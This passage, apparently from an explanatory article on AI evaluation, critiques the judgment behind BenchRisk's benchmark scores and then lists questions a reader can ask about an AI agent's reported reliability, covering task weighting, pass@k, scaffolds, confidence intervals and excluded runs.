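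The scores depend on judgment. When five of the researchers independently scored one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. The highest-scoring benchmark, AILuminate, also shares an author with BenchRisk, and McGregor and colleagues plan to accept benchmark builders' statements about their precautions without requiring proof. Nor does a score of 70 for correctness show how far a success rate might be from the truth. The list of problems is therefore more useful than the scores, since a reader can check which problems apply to the decision at hand.

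### Questions for a reader of a reliability claim

- **Which tasks does the number cover, and how much does each kind count?** Without the weights, a company may expect 67% from an agent that will complete 46% of its tasks.
- **When did the evaluator choose the class?** If it was after seeing the results, the class may have won its place by having the best score.
- **What counted as a success, and how many attempts did the system get?** A high pass@8 can hide a system that usually fails on its first attempt.
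- **Which scaffold, tools and budget produced the result?** A customer who uses a different configuration may be relying on a system that nobody tested.
- **Does the interval cover new tasks or only the ones tested?** Running the same 400 tasks many times makes an interval narrow without showing how the agent would do on others.
- **How many results come from the kind of task that matters most?** Six hundred clean results provide little reassurance about disputed claims if only 60 of them were disputes.
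- **Which other systems or people is the result compared with?** A high rank in a weak group is easy to mistake for a high success rate.
- **What did the evaluator leave out?** Discarded tasks, excluded runs and unpublished variants can all raise a score without making the system any better.
- **Has anyone checked the prediction against real use?** If not, the agent's work may pass the tests but be rejected by the people who need it.
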